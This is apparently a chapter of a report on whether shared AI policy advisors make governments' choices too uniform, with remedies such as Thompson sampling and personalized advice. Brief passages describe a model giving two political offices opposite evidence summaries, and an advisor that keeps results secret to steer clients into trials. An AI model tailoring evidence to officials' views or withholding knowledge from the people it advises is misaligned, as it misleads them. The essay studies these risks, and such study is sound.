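Two large studies have tracked whether governments act on evidence. Both measured what officials did as well as what they thought of the advice, though neither involved AI.

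*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to see the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they saw them. They valued large studies more than small ones, but on average did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country. In the other, telling some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send them.

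A rise of ten percentage points in adoption is a large effect for a piece of information, but if fifty states responded the same way, only about five more would adopt the policy. Reminder letters are also cheap, simple and uncontroversial, so advice to change how schools teach reading would probably have a smaller effect. An AI advisor could have a larger effect than a briefing, because it can answer objections and draft the letter. The mayors' lack of interest in where a study came from is less reassuring, because it suggests that some officials would accept a well-tested policy from a place very different from their own.

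*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials with a team of behavioral scientists. Most of the trials tested changes to letters and other messages, for example to get more residents to pay a bill. The cities had asked for help, run the trials themselves and seen results from their own residents, yet they adopted the new version in only 27% of cases. Stronger evidence made little difference. Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent that kind of message. Cities kept the improved version about two-thirds of the time when they did, but only about 12% of the time when the trial had introduced a new message.

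The researchers' main explanation is inertia. Once staff have edited a letter that goes out every month, the change stays unless somebody reverses it, whereas a new letter stops unless somebody arranges to keep sending it. Inertia would likewise make an AI model's edits to existing documents more likely to last than new programs it proposes. Shared advice may therefore make governments' letters and forms more alike long before their programs. That would fit Burtch's finding that contestants' code converged in style more clearly than in approach.

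Inertia makes cautious advice easy to follow. Keeping an old reading program, for example, requires no new money, meetings or staff. The low adoption rate in American cities shows that officials often disregard advice to change, but they might still follow advice to keep what they have. Such advice changes the outcome, however, only when it reaches someone who was about to try something new.

Suppose again that each of fifty states has an independent 5% chance of trying an unproven policy, and that a shared advisor tells them all not to. Some states obey and the others decide as before:

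| States that follow the advice | Chance that at least one state tries the policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 25 | 72% |
| 40 | 40% |
| 45 | 23% |
| 50 | 0% |

Little is lost if a random half of the states follow the advice, but the states that follow it may not be random. If officials who like new policies also like new technology, the states most likely to experiment will also use AI the most. Suppose that only ten states would ever try the policy, each with a 25% chance. The average number of trials is still 2.5, but if those ten states follow the advisor, no state will try the policy, even if no others follow it.

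### Proxy advisors and executive pay

Investment funds own shares in thousands of companies and have to vote on questions such as executives' pay. Many buy voting recommendations from proxy advisory firms, two of which, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the American market. These firms may be the closest existing parallel to a shared AI advisor.

A fund might vote with its advisor because both have noticed the same bad pay plan. To separate the advisor's influence from this kind of agreement, Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, used a cutoff in the rules of ISS, a proxy advisor. ISS examined companies more closely if their shareholder returns fell below a certain level, so companies just below it were more likely to get a negative recommendation than nearly identical companies just above it. A negative recommendation reduced support for the pay plan by about 25 percentage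 points.

*Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) examined whether companies changed their pay plans before the shareholder vote toward features that the advisors were known to favor. A significant number of companies did, apparently to avoid a negative recommendation. Their share prices fell slightly on average when they announced the changes, so investors seem to have thought the new plans made the companies less valuable. Investors can be wrong, and the researchers did not measure how varied pay plans were across the market. Still, the study is rare evidence that shared advice changed decisions and may have made them worse.

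The advisors had this influence partly because following them was easy to defend. A fund gains little by researching one vote among thousands, and American regulators had allowed funds to meet their voting duties by relying on an independent advisor. The boards were not the advisors' clients, but they then adapted to the recommendations they expected. Something similar could happen in government if auditors or journalists began to ask why an agency had departed from a model's recommendation. Even an agency head who had never consulted the model might then choose whatever it was likely to recommend.

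Clients, companies and politicians resisted proxy advisors' influence. Large fund managers have their own voting staff and often depart from the standard recommendations. In 2025, Glass Lewis said that from 2027 it would stop offering a single set of house recommendations and instead help clients apply their own policies. In January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management business was dropping outside proxy advisors in the United States and using an in-house AI tool. This might make votes more varied, unless other funds build similar tools on the same few models.

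### Model bills in state legislatures

Interest groups write model bills that legislators can introduce in any state. Researchers can detect copies with software that finds long stretches of shared text. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them became law. The method misses bills that borrow an idea in new words, and it cannot show whether a legislator would have written something similar without the model.

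Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, compared state laws with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the conservative group behind the Iowa union bill. He found that legislators relied on these bills more when they had fewer resources for developing policy themselves.

Matching text can show that laws are alike, but not whether they are bad. One well-studied case is the expansion of the right to use deadly force in self-defense, which Florida enacted in 2005 and ALEC then promoted as a model law. *Does Strengthening Self-Defense Law Deter Crime or Escalate Violence?* (Cheng and Hoekstra, 2013) compared crime in more than 20 states that had expanded this right with crime in states that had not. The laws did not reduce burglary, robbery or serious assault, and homicides rose by about 8%. Not all of these states acted because of ALEC,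 so the result is better evidence about the policy than about ALEC's influence.

The researchers could measure the harm because many states had not adopted the law and the others had adopted it in different years. If all fifty had followed the same advice in the same year, the law's effect would have been very hard to separate from a national rise in violence, and the harm could have gone undetected.

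After a neighborhood watch volunteer in Florida shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed teenager, in 2012, public pressure eventually led several large companies to leave ALEC, and ALEC closed the task force that had handled such bills. Most of the laws stayed in force. An advisor can withdraw its advice quickly, but laws based on that advice remain until each legislature finds the votes to repeal them.

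### One IMF, many countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews the economies of nearly all countries and lends to those in financial trouble, usually on conditions. *Fiscal Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs* (2003), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that budget targets varied a great deal across its loan programs and that some programs even allowed larger deficits. The office therefore rejected the long-standing criticism that the IMF prescribes the same budget cuts everywhere. However, it found a shared error in the programs, which tended to overestimate how fast economies would recover.

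Advice can thus differ from country to country and still be wrong for the same reason, as happened again after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), the IMF economists Blanchard and Leigh compared growth forecasts for European countries with actual growth. For each extra 1% of national income in planned spending cuts or tax increases, growth was about one percentage point lower than forecast. Forecasters had apparently underestimated the damage from such measures. As with the self-defense laws, the mistake became visible because governments had done different things. If they had all planned measures of the same size, the economists could not have linked larger measures to larger errors.

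The advice was more uniform in the years before the crisis. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), another report by the evaluation office, drew on internal documents and interviews. It blamed groupthink among the staff, who thought a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. The report is evidence of uniform thinking, but it does not measure how far governments followed the advice. Many governments and private banks held the same view anyway.

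Countries that urgently need money have little choice but to follow the IMF's advice, while others can refuse it. Malaysia restricted the movement of money out of the country in 1998, against the prevailing advice. Kaplan and Rodrik (2001), in *Did the Malaysian Capital Controls Work?*, concluded that it recovered faster than countries under IMF programs had at a similar stage. Other economists disagreed, because the worst of the crisis may already have passed by the time Malaysia acted. In 2012, the IMF formally accepted that such controls can be useful in some circumstances. Malaysia's choice was not the only reason for this change, but it gave economists a case that they debated for over a decade.

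### Growing alike without an advisor

Institutions were becoming more alike long before they could ask an AI model anything. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organizations in the same field resemble one another so closely, and argued that they often converge without becoming more efficient. They called the process isomorphism and described three sources of it:

- Coercion: governments and funders impose common rules. Schools that receive the same federal grant, for instance, have to keep the same records.
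- Imitation: organizations that are unsure what works copy those that seem successful. When Japan modernized in the late nineteenth century, it sent officials to study the French army and the British navy.
- Professional norms: managers learn the same methods at similar universities and take them along when they change jobs.

Organizations can converge without a common advisor, although DiMaggio and Powell note that large organizations choose from a small group of consulting firms, which spread a few organizational models. They also predict that organizations will copy each other more when their goals are unclear, when they don't understand how their methods produce results, and when they can see few alternatives. School systems and welfare agencies fit that description well.

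AI advice would partly replace older influences that already lead institutions to choose similar policies. A state that asks a model which reading program to buy might otherwise have asked a neighboring state, hired a consultant or chosen the one its education director learned about in graduate school.

When states copy neighbors or fellow partisans, differences remain between groups of states. An AI advisor used in every state could remove those differences, or it could preserve them by adapting its advice to the politics of whoever asks, as happened in AlgorithmWatch's test. Researchers could study this by following agencies that got the same AI tool at different times and checking whether their policies became more like those of other users than they would have without it. Governments would need to record when each agency got access, which is far easier than recording every prompt.

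### Could cheap analysis add variety?

If small governments copy others' policies because they cannot afford their own analysis, cheap AI analysis might let them stop. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) found that state legislatures with fewer resources copied more text from earlier states' laws. A part-time legislator who now takes a model bill from an interest group could instead ask an AI for five ways to reach the same goal, an estimate of each one's local cost, and a draft of the one that best suits the district.

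Suppose 40 small towns use the same standard housing ordinance because none can pay for a study, and AI then lets each town design its own. Even if 32 of them end up with the same new design, the other eight have something different, so there is more variety than before. For towns in this position, an advisor could give quite repetitive advice and still add to exploration. The same outcome would reduce variety among 40 cities that already had good analysts and 40 different ordinances.

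Some of the tools already exist, and Tavares cites PolicyEngine, which simulates how a policy change would affect budgets and citizens. Tavares runs a company that sells AI analysis of policy and so has an interest in the idea, but simulations like this did once require a team of economists.

So far, the governments with the most to gain seem poorly placed to benefit. Another chapter of the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites American surveys in which only 20% of states' chief information officers and 25% of local technology executives were even slightly confident that their staff had the expertise to deal with generative AI. In the British union survey, Civil Service World reports, AI use was less common among junior managers and those outside London. These gaps in skill and access may close as the tools get easier to use.

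Other governments also learn nothing from new designs unless somebody follows up on the results, and public bodies do this poorly even for AI projects. The OECD tried to trace AI projects that it had described in earlier reports and found few updates on how they had turned out. It also quotes a British parliamentary committee, which found that the government had "no systematic mechanism for bringing together learning from pilots". A small town's results are also noisy, since a change in a few dozen households can come from chance. AI analysis could help by finding similar towns for comparison or combining results from several towns. No study appears to have tested whether small governments with access to AI adopt policies that their neighbors have not tried.

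## How could an advisor be built to preserve variety?

An AI advisor can reduce exploration by undervaluing untested policies, or by giving every client the same answer. Most proposed remedies deal with only one of these faults. Some also leave a client slightly worse off this year so that others know more later, and one works only if the advisor withholds its knowledge from its clients.

### Randomized advice

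An advisor could choose its recommendations partly at random. Picking any option at random in some rounds, the simplest remedy for greedy choice, wastes trials on options that past results have already ruled out. Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for assigning patients to medical treatments, is more selective. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe it in these steps:

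1. For each option, work out how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far.
2. Draw one success rate at random for each option, with likelier rates having a higher chance.
3. Choose the option with the highest draw.
4. Record the result, update the probabilities and start again.

Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw. Draws vary little for an option with a long record but widely for one with a short record, which therefore sometimes gets the highest draw. In the tutorial's example, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, another in 400 of 1,000 and a third in two of five. A greedy player would choose the first option and probably never return to the third. Thompson sampling chooses the first 82% of the time, the second almost never and the third 18% of the time, matching the probability that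 each option is the best.

Random advice reduces correlation only if the advisor makes a separate draw for each state. If fifty states ask for advice and each gets its own draw, the advisor will tell about nine of them to try the third option. If it makes one draw for everybody, there is an 82% chance that no state tries the option and an 18% chance that all fifty do.

The cost to each client is usually small. Suppose that states know exactly how well their current reading program works. A new program looks somewhat worse, but its true average is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If beliefs about it follow a bell curve, Thompson sampling gives these results:

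| | Looks 1 point worse | Looks 3 points worse | Looks 6 points worse | Looks 9 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a state is told to try it | 40% | 23% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Average number of trials among fifty states | 20 | 11 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Average loss per state, in points | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Trying a program that looks nearly as good as the best one loses little, and the advisor rarely recommends one that looks much worse. In this example, the average loss is at most about 17% of the standard deviation, or 0.68 points.

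Random draws do not remove a variance penalty, so a developer would have to correct it separately. If the advisor first deducts 3 points because the new program is uncertain, a program that looks 6 points worse moves to the last column, and the average number of trials falls from 3.3 to 0.6.

Separate draws matter even more when results take years to arrive. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated many agents that learn at the same time and share their data. In one test, each agent picked one of ten routes, could not switch, and learned the route's value only at the end. All ten routes looked equally good on average, but some were slightly more uncertain than others. An optimistic rule similar to UCB1 sent every agent down the most uncertain route until enough results came back. When each agent instead made its own random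 draw, the agents spread out across the routes, and 100 of them achieved the same average regret as 100,000 agents using the optimistic rule. Optimism can therefore correct an advisor's caution and still leave choices as correlated as before.

An agent that draws afresh at every step may turn back before it has learned anything. In a harder test, where agents had to find the best path through a network, total regret was 191% higher when agents redrew at each step, and 50% higher under the optimistic rule, than when each agent kept the same random numbers throughout. Keeping the random numbers, which Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call seed sampling, lets agents respond to new evidence without changing direction arbitrarily. A state that starts a three-year trial on an advisor's recommendation would need the same consistency. The follow-up paper *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement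 Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage for seed sampling when agents learn to balance a pole on a moving cart.

Companies including Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn have used Thompson sampling, often to choose advertisements or recommendations. A website can try a new advertisement on a few visitors and have the results within minutes. Russo and colleagues contrast this with a highway billboard, which every driver sees and may change only every few months, so a bad choice costs far more and yields less information. Most public policies are more like the billboard. Thompson sampling also does poorly when there is little time to use what a trial reveals, so it suits a program that a state can revise every year better than a pension rule that will stand for decades.

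Thompson sampling is a rule of thumb, and *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that it does not come from a standard optimization method. It does not calculate how informative a trial would be. In the first column of the table, about 20 states would try the same new program at once, although three or four might have been enough to evaluate it. An advisor with many clients would do better to limit the number of simultaneous trials and to exclude dangerous or irreversible policies before sampling.

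Current AI advisors do not normally keep the explicit probabilities that the method needs. A developer could connect the model to a separate program that records trials and makes the draws. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, is a poor substitute because that randomness need not match the probability that a policy is best.

### Recommendations that induce exploration

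Clients may reject random advice if another option looks better to them. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how an advisor can get self-interested clients to explore without paying them. The method relies on the advisor knowing more than the client.

In their example, each client chooses once between two options with fixed but unknown values. The established option is worth somewhere between −1 and 5, with every value equally likely, so its average is 2. The untested option is worth between −5 and 5, so its average is 0. The first client therefore chooses the established option, and the advisor learns its value.

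If the advisor publishes that value, the second client will try the untested option only if the established one turned out to be worth less than 0, which has a one in six chance of happening. If it is worth more, every later client will choose the established option, as the first did.

Suppose the advisor keeps the value secret and recommends the untested option whenever the established one is worth 1 or less. The second client knows this rule but not the value. If the advisor recommends the untested option, the client concludes that the established one is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average, which is no better than the untested option. The client therefore has no reason to refuse, and the chance of a trial doubles to one in three.

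The third client is easier to persuade. A recommendation to use the untested option may now mean that the second client tried it and found it better, or that the advisor wants the third client to be the first to try it. Because the client cannot tell which, the possible benefit in the first case makes up for the expected loss in the second. The advisor can then recommend a trial even when the established option is worth more than 1. By continuing this way, it can ensure that one of the first few clients tries the untested option, and recommend the better option to everyone afterward.

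In this example, later clients get an average of 2 if nobody explores, about 2.25 with full disclosure, and 2.6, the best possible average, under the secret policy. Kremer and colleagues proved that the number of clients who have to explore stays below a fixed limit, however many clients there are.

However, clients who explore may lose a lot. If the established option is worth 4 and the advisor persuades a client to try the untested one, the client gives up 4 on average. The client has good reason to follow the recommendation given what they know, but would not if they knew everything the advisor knows.

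The navigation app Waze does something similar. According to Kremer and colleagues, its president admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver along a route because it has no information about that route. The app cannot do this too often, or drivers will stop using it.

The method suits governments less well than drivers, because states publish test scores and budgets, and an advisor is rarely the only one who knows how a neighbor's policy turned out. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) describes an extension in which clients see the recommendations their contacts received, but not the results. The advisor can also persuade clients to try an untested option only if there is a real chance that the established one is worse than the untested one is expected to be. If every client knows that the established reading program is at least that good, the advisor cannot persuade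 anyone to switch by keeping results secret.

The least promising options may also go untried for a long time. In a version with several options, *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2018) finds that the best plan explores an option only after the advisor knows the values of all those that looked better beforehand. An unusual policy that most experts doubt would therefore come last, even if it has a small chance of being excellent.

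Induced exploration is a remedy for clients' short-sightedness, which *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) attributes to a preference for leaving the burden of trying things to others. It is not designed to produce lasting variety. Once the advisor knows which option is better, it recommends that option to everybody. This is right if the option works equally well everywhere, but not if its results differ between states.

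Some alternatives require less secrecy. If clients agree to the rule before learning their place in line, and every place is equally likely, they share the advisor's interest in the average client doing well. States could likewise agree to a rule for trials before anyone knows which state will go first. An advisor with money could also subsidize the trial. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner who can make payments should spend the whole budget on persuading the second client, since early information helps everyone who comes later. A federal grant to the first state that tries a policy would work the same way.

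### Advice that fits the client

Advice can also vary because clients' circumstances differ. Suppose the state with the best reading scores averages 76 using a structured program and specialist coaches. A second state has no coaches and averages 68 with its own program. The structured program would lower its average to 63, while a third program would raise it to 70. An advisor that copies the leading state would recommend the structured program to the second state, but one that accounts for the lack of coaches would recommend the third program.

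Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, tested this idea in a simulation of scientific research. Each of 100 research teams has to make 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. AI can advise on ten of them, such as how to analyze data, but not on the other ten, such as how to win patients' trust. In each round, a team may copy a more successful contact, change one decision by itself or ask the AI, and it adopts a change only if its overall result improves. The researchers compared three kinds of AI advisor with having no AI:

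- The uniform advisor recommends the ten AI-related decisions of whichever team is currently doing best.
- The randomized advisor recommends those of a team picked at random from the top tenth.
- The personalized advisor finds the single change among the ten that would most improve the results of the team that asked.

Uniform advice improved the final result only when the ten decisions covered by AI were largely independent of the other ten and teams used the AI moderately. It also helped if teams could explore only a few decisions by themselves. When the two sets were more closely connected, uniform advice did little good at best, and it did harm when teams relied on it heavily.

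Uniform advice also reduced the variety of the teams' approaches during the search by an average of 25%. This was not always harmful, because the teams sometimes converged on a good solution. But teams with broad expertise often gained early and then ended up worse off than they would have been without AI, because everyone settled too soon on the same mediocre approach.

Randomizing the advice helped when the two sets of decisions were independent. When they were completely independent, it slightly outperformed personalized advice, because a good set of AI-related decisions then worked for every team and randomizing kept several good sets in use. When the decisions were connected, randomizing gave teams different recommendations, but they were still unsuitable.

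Personalized advice helped under a much wider range of conditions. At low rates of use, it preserved as much variety as having no AI, or slightly more. To check that personalization was responsible, Fazelpour and colleagues also tested an advisor that, like the uniform one, copied all ten decisions from another team, but chose the team whose decisions would work best for the team asking. It did far better than the uniform advisor. Teams gained even more when they focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI could not help with.

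The personalized advisor knows exactly what each team is doing and how every possible change would turn out, which gives it a large advantage over real advisors. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but an advisor that misjudges a whole category of policies in the same direction could do much worse. The teams can also recognize bad advice at once and lose only one round, whereas a state that follows bad advice about reading may not find out for years.

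The simulation is better evidence about correlation than about caution, because teams can evaluate any change before adopting it, so nobody has to accept a risky trial to learn whether a policy works. Variety was useful during the search, but all the communities eventually settled on nearly identical solutions.

For a state, the main burden of personalized advice is supplying the necessary information. Much of what determines whether a program works, such as how principals treat new teachers, may not be written down. Even a complete description may not be enough with current models. When models advised businesses, details of a company's situation only modestly changed the fashionable strategies they recommended. A personalized advisor could also adapt to what officials already believe, as happened when a model gave two political offices opposite summaries of the evidence on AI regulation.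 Fazelpour and colleagues warn that their model leaves out this kind of confirmation bias.

### Varied wording and varied policy

Fifty states could receive fifty differently written memos that all recommend the same reading program. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models variety in writing style, and its results help show how that differs from variety in policy.

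In one model of AI-assisted writing, each writer has a preferred style and partly adopts the style of an AI assistant. If every writer moves 60% of the way toward the same assistant's style, the differences between writers shrink to 40% of what they were. Retraining the shared assistant on their writing changes the style they converge on, but not how far apart they end up. If each writer instead has a personalized assistant, which draws two-thirds of what it newly learns from that writer and the rest from everyone, the model's formula implies that the differences shrink only to about 67%. In simulations, the final variety of styles was three times as great with fully personalized learning as with fully shared learning.

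Writers in the model also conform more than is best for the group, because each ignores the value that others place on having distinctive writers, much as a state can ignore what its neighbors would learn from a trial. But Thejaswi and colleagues deliberately leave out the content of the writing. A personalized assistant might preserve a governor's way of speaking while recommending the same policy as everywhere else, and a uniform assistant might describe very different policies in the same bland wording.

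A developer that wants to preserve policy variety has to measure how much the advisor's recommendations vary. It could ask the advisor for recommendations on behalf of many realistic agencies, label the main action in each answer and count how often each action appears. Ordinary text similarity scores would be misleading because they also reflect shared topics and differences in length.

Even a count of distinct policies is not enough, because an advisor can always increase variety by giving some clients bad advice. Suppose there are ten reading programs. One is the best of those tested, eight have proved 10 points worse, and one is untested but expected to score 1 point worse. An advisor recommends the best tested program to 45 states and picks from the ten at random for the other five. On average, four of those five states get a program known to be bad and lose a combined 40 points, while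 the chance that any state tries the untested program is at most even. Asking one state to try the untested program would guarantee a trial, with an expected loss of one point.

Variety is useful for learning only if it includes options that might turn out to be best somewhere. A better measure of variety would be the number of plausible but uncertain policies that at least one client tries, reported alongside the expected loss to those clients.

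### Training for variety

Developers could also build variety into the model itself. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three ways for one AI system to serve people who disagree:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- A steerable model answers from a particular perspective when a user asks for it.
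- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as some population of people would.

These approaches would have different effects if fifty states wanted advice about reading. The Overton approach gives every state the same list, which helps if officials would otherwise never hear of an unusual program, but all of them may still pick the familiar program. Steerable advice preserves variety among states with different values but adds none among states that share the same values. Distributional advice comes closest to restoring variety. If 10% of reading specialists favor an untested program, the advisor would recommend it to an average of five states.

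Distributional advice recommends an option according to how many specialists favor it, whereas Thompson sampling recommends it according to how likely it is to be the best. The two methods may give similar advice if specialists judge well. But a model that imitates specialists will repeat any mistake that most of them make, and a policy that none of them favors will never be tried.

Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that ordinary alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic. Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected repetitive answers from later models, which suggests that the problem persisted. Some newer methods try to reverse it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models list several answers with a probability for each, which made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Sorensen and colleagues' later method, *Spectrum Tuning*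 (2025), trains models on many tasks that have a range of valid answers, and generally improved how well models covered that range.

These methods show that a model can produce more variety than its usual answers suggest. Their effect on policy advice is less clear. A list of five reading programs with probabilities would be useful to an official, but the probabilities might reflect how often people write about each program rather than how well it works. If all fifty officials choose the first program on the list, the variety disappears again.

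Another approach is to train several models so that they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines this for models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of misjudging a given applicant. The chance that all five are wrong is 10% if they are copies of one model, but one in 100,000 if each learned from a separate set of data.

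Collecting five full sets of data is expensive, so Cohen and colleagues ask how much independence a developer can get from a single set. A simple method is to train each model on a different part of the data. Each model may be a little less accurate, but under some conditions two models trained on separate halves are less likely to share an error than two copies of a model trained on all the data.

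The researchers also considered training each model on the same data with a different random seed, which works if errors come mainly from chance in the training process. They proved a guarantee for methods whose answers depend mostly on the seed and little on the sample of data. Suppose that with the same seed, two samples lead to the same answer at least 99% of the time. Then, for at least 90% of the samples a developer might have, the chance that all five models are wrong about the applicant above is at most about 0.24%. But methods this stable need so much data that splitting it is usually more practical.

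Random variation cannot supply information that the data lack. If a type of applicant is so rare that a data set is expected to contain just one, there is about a 37% chance that the data set contains none. In that case, all the models may wrongly reject every such applicant. Reducing the chance of having none to 1% requires about 4.6 times as much data.

An untested policy is an extreme case of this problem. Every model trained on published evaluations lacks results for such a policy, regardless of the model's seed or which half of the evaluations it learned from. Different seeds might produce different predictions about the policy, and one model could therefore recommend it, but only a trial can supply the missing evidence. Cohen and colleagues also leave text-generating models to future work, so their guarantees do not yet cover an AI advisor's policy memos.

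### Telling clients what a trial would teach

An advisor could keep its recommendation the same but tell the client more. For each untested policy, it could report how uncertain the expected result is, what other institutions would learn from a trial, and what similar institutions are already doing. For the earlier example of a policy that yields either 70 or 44, it might report both the small expected loss in the trial year and the much larger later gains to the state and its neighbors.

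This takes the client little more than reading time, and no client has to accept worse advice without knowing it. It mainly addresses caution and short-sightedness. An official who may reject the policy after comparing only this year's averages has a reason to try it if the advice also shows the later gain. The gain to other states affects the decision only if the official cares about them or someone offers to pay. A research office that funds trials could use the same figures to decide which state to support.

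An advisor that emphasizes how little anyone knows about a policy may also discourage officials who dislike unknown odds. It could reduce this effect by suggesting a way to limit the uncertainty, such as a trial in ten schools with a date for reviewing the results. Such information might influence officials, since Brazilian mayors acted on evidence about tax reminder letters. But the mayors learned that a policy worked, and officials may respond differently when they learn that nobody knows whether a policy works.

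Telling officials what other institutions are doing could increase or reduce variety. This information helped the simulated shipping agents spread out, but officials might copy a popular program or wait for the results of a neighbor's trial. Publishing results can also reduce exploration, as it did in Kremer and colleagues' example.

The advisor could instead point out what is missing, for instance that no rural state has tried a promising program. If it tells every rural state this, they may all start a trial, or each may assume that another will. Randomizing the recommendation separately for each state would help, because the advisor could set the odds so that only a few are likely to be told to try the program.

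An advisor with access to its clients' plans could preserve more variety by keeping a register of trials and suggesting a different program once three states had committed to the same one. States would have to agree to share their plans, and companies that sell competing advisors would need a common register, because each would otherwise see only its own clients' plans.

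## Should advisors be trained to preserve heterogeneity?

Developers who trained an advisor to keep governments' policies different from one another would be making a political choice as well as a technical one. Such training is easiest to justify for cheap, reversible trials, because every state gains if a few go first, and hard to justify when a trial could harm people outside the state that runs it. Even for cheap, reversible trials, public funding and evaluation could preserve much of the same variety without giving a company control over how much governments differ.

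### A rule every state would accept

A developer's training decision works much like a policy because it sets how an AI advisor behaves with all its clients at once. Slight overcaution in the advisor can therefore affect far more clients than it would in a single human consultant.

The earlier policy loses 8 on average in its trial year, but has a 20% chance of showing every state how to gain 20 a year. If all fifty states use one advisor, its developer could have it tell every state to wait, or have it independently give each state a 5% chance of being told to run the trial. Under the second rule, each state expects to lose 0.4 in the trial year. There is a 92% chance that at least one state runs the trial, so each state also expects to gain about 3.7 in every later year. Before the draws, even a completely selfish state should prefer the second rule.

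However, each state would do even better by leaving the arrangement. If one state switches to an advisor that never recommends such trials, it saves 0.4 and still learns from the other 49. Its later gains fall by only about 0.016 a year, so it stays ahead for about 25 years. A rival company could win customers by promising advice that serves only the client. Hedden and Raghavan argue that no social planner can simply choose the right algorithm for everyone, and that nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse so that future customers can learn from it. They add that users have not deserted the online platforms that experiment on them. But a failed reading program wastes a school year, far more than the few seconds lost to a poor search result.

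Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modeled a similar conflict among people who use AI for creative work. Each person learns a skill by copying the most skilled person they can find. Most end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better, and the next generation copies those few. AI reduces both the typical copying error and the spread of results. In the researchers' main comparison, people who only take suggestions from AI have 20% less error and 5% less spread, while people who let it do most of the work have 50% less of both. Suppose that 100 people all copy the same person, with a typical error of 4 and a spread of 1. The model's formulas then imply these skill levels, relative to the person they copied:

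| | Average learner | Best of 100 learners |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| AI for suggestions | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| AI for most of the work | −1.7 | +0.6 |

In a model by Zhong and colleagues, heavy users of AI do best on average, so other people imitate them and heavy use takes over. The group then improves more slowly, because its progress depends on its best learner and AI narrows the range of results. In the simulations, groups of heavy users led at first, but groups of light users overtook them after 18 generations. Light use could survive only when people mixed mainly within their own group and groups competed. Zhong and colleagues assumed how much AI narrows results, so the model shows what would follow from that assumption, not how strong the effect is. The model suggests that states buying advice separately would gradually drop any advisor that preserved variety, while a group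 of states buying advice together might keep one.

### Mill and the multiplicity principle

The classic defense of variety is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wanted people to be free to try "different experiments of living", because people are fallible and can learn what a way of life is worth only when somebody tries it. He expected few of these experiments to improve on established practice, but thought that without them human life would become "a stagnant pool".

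Mill applied the same idea to government. He thought government operations tend to be alike everywhere, while individuals and voluntary associations produce endless variety. He wanted the state to collect the results of their trials and pass them on. For local government, he recommended spreading power as widely as efficiency allows and centralizing information as much as possible.

Mill's argument supports letting states decide separately and share their results more than it supports an advisor that steers them toward different policies. Mill valued the act of choosing as well as the variety it produces, and a state that adopts an unusual program because a model assigned it at random has exercised no more judgment than one that copies its neighbor. He also limited the freedom to experiment to what people do "at their own risk and peril", but a legislature also puts at risk the residents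 who voted against it and children who cannot vote. And he denied that any locality had a right to let its mismanagement affect others.

Michal Shur-Ofry, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has proposed "multiplicity" as a principle for governing AI. Steigman (2025) summarizes her argument in *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview*. Chatbots tend to give the most popular answers. For example, ChatGPT offered names like Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria when asked for notable people of the nineteenth century. Shur-Ofry wants developers to present alternatives or tell users that other answers exist. She also wants people to have access to several AI systems and learn to compare their answers.

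An advisor could do all of this without recommending different policies to different states. An official who asks about reading would see five programs instead of one and could still choose any of them. Multiplicity is therefore easier to defend than a target for heterogeneity, but it may achieve less, since fifty officials could all pick the first program on the list. Shur-Ofry's examples also come mostly from culture, where a question like which television series are best has no correct answer, while some reading programs do teach more children to read than others.

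### Whose interests should the advisor serve?

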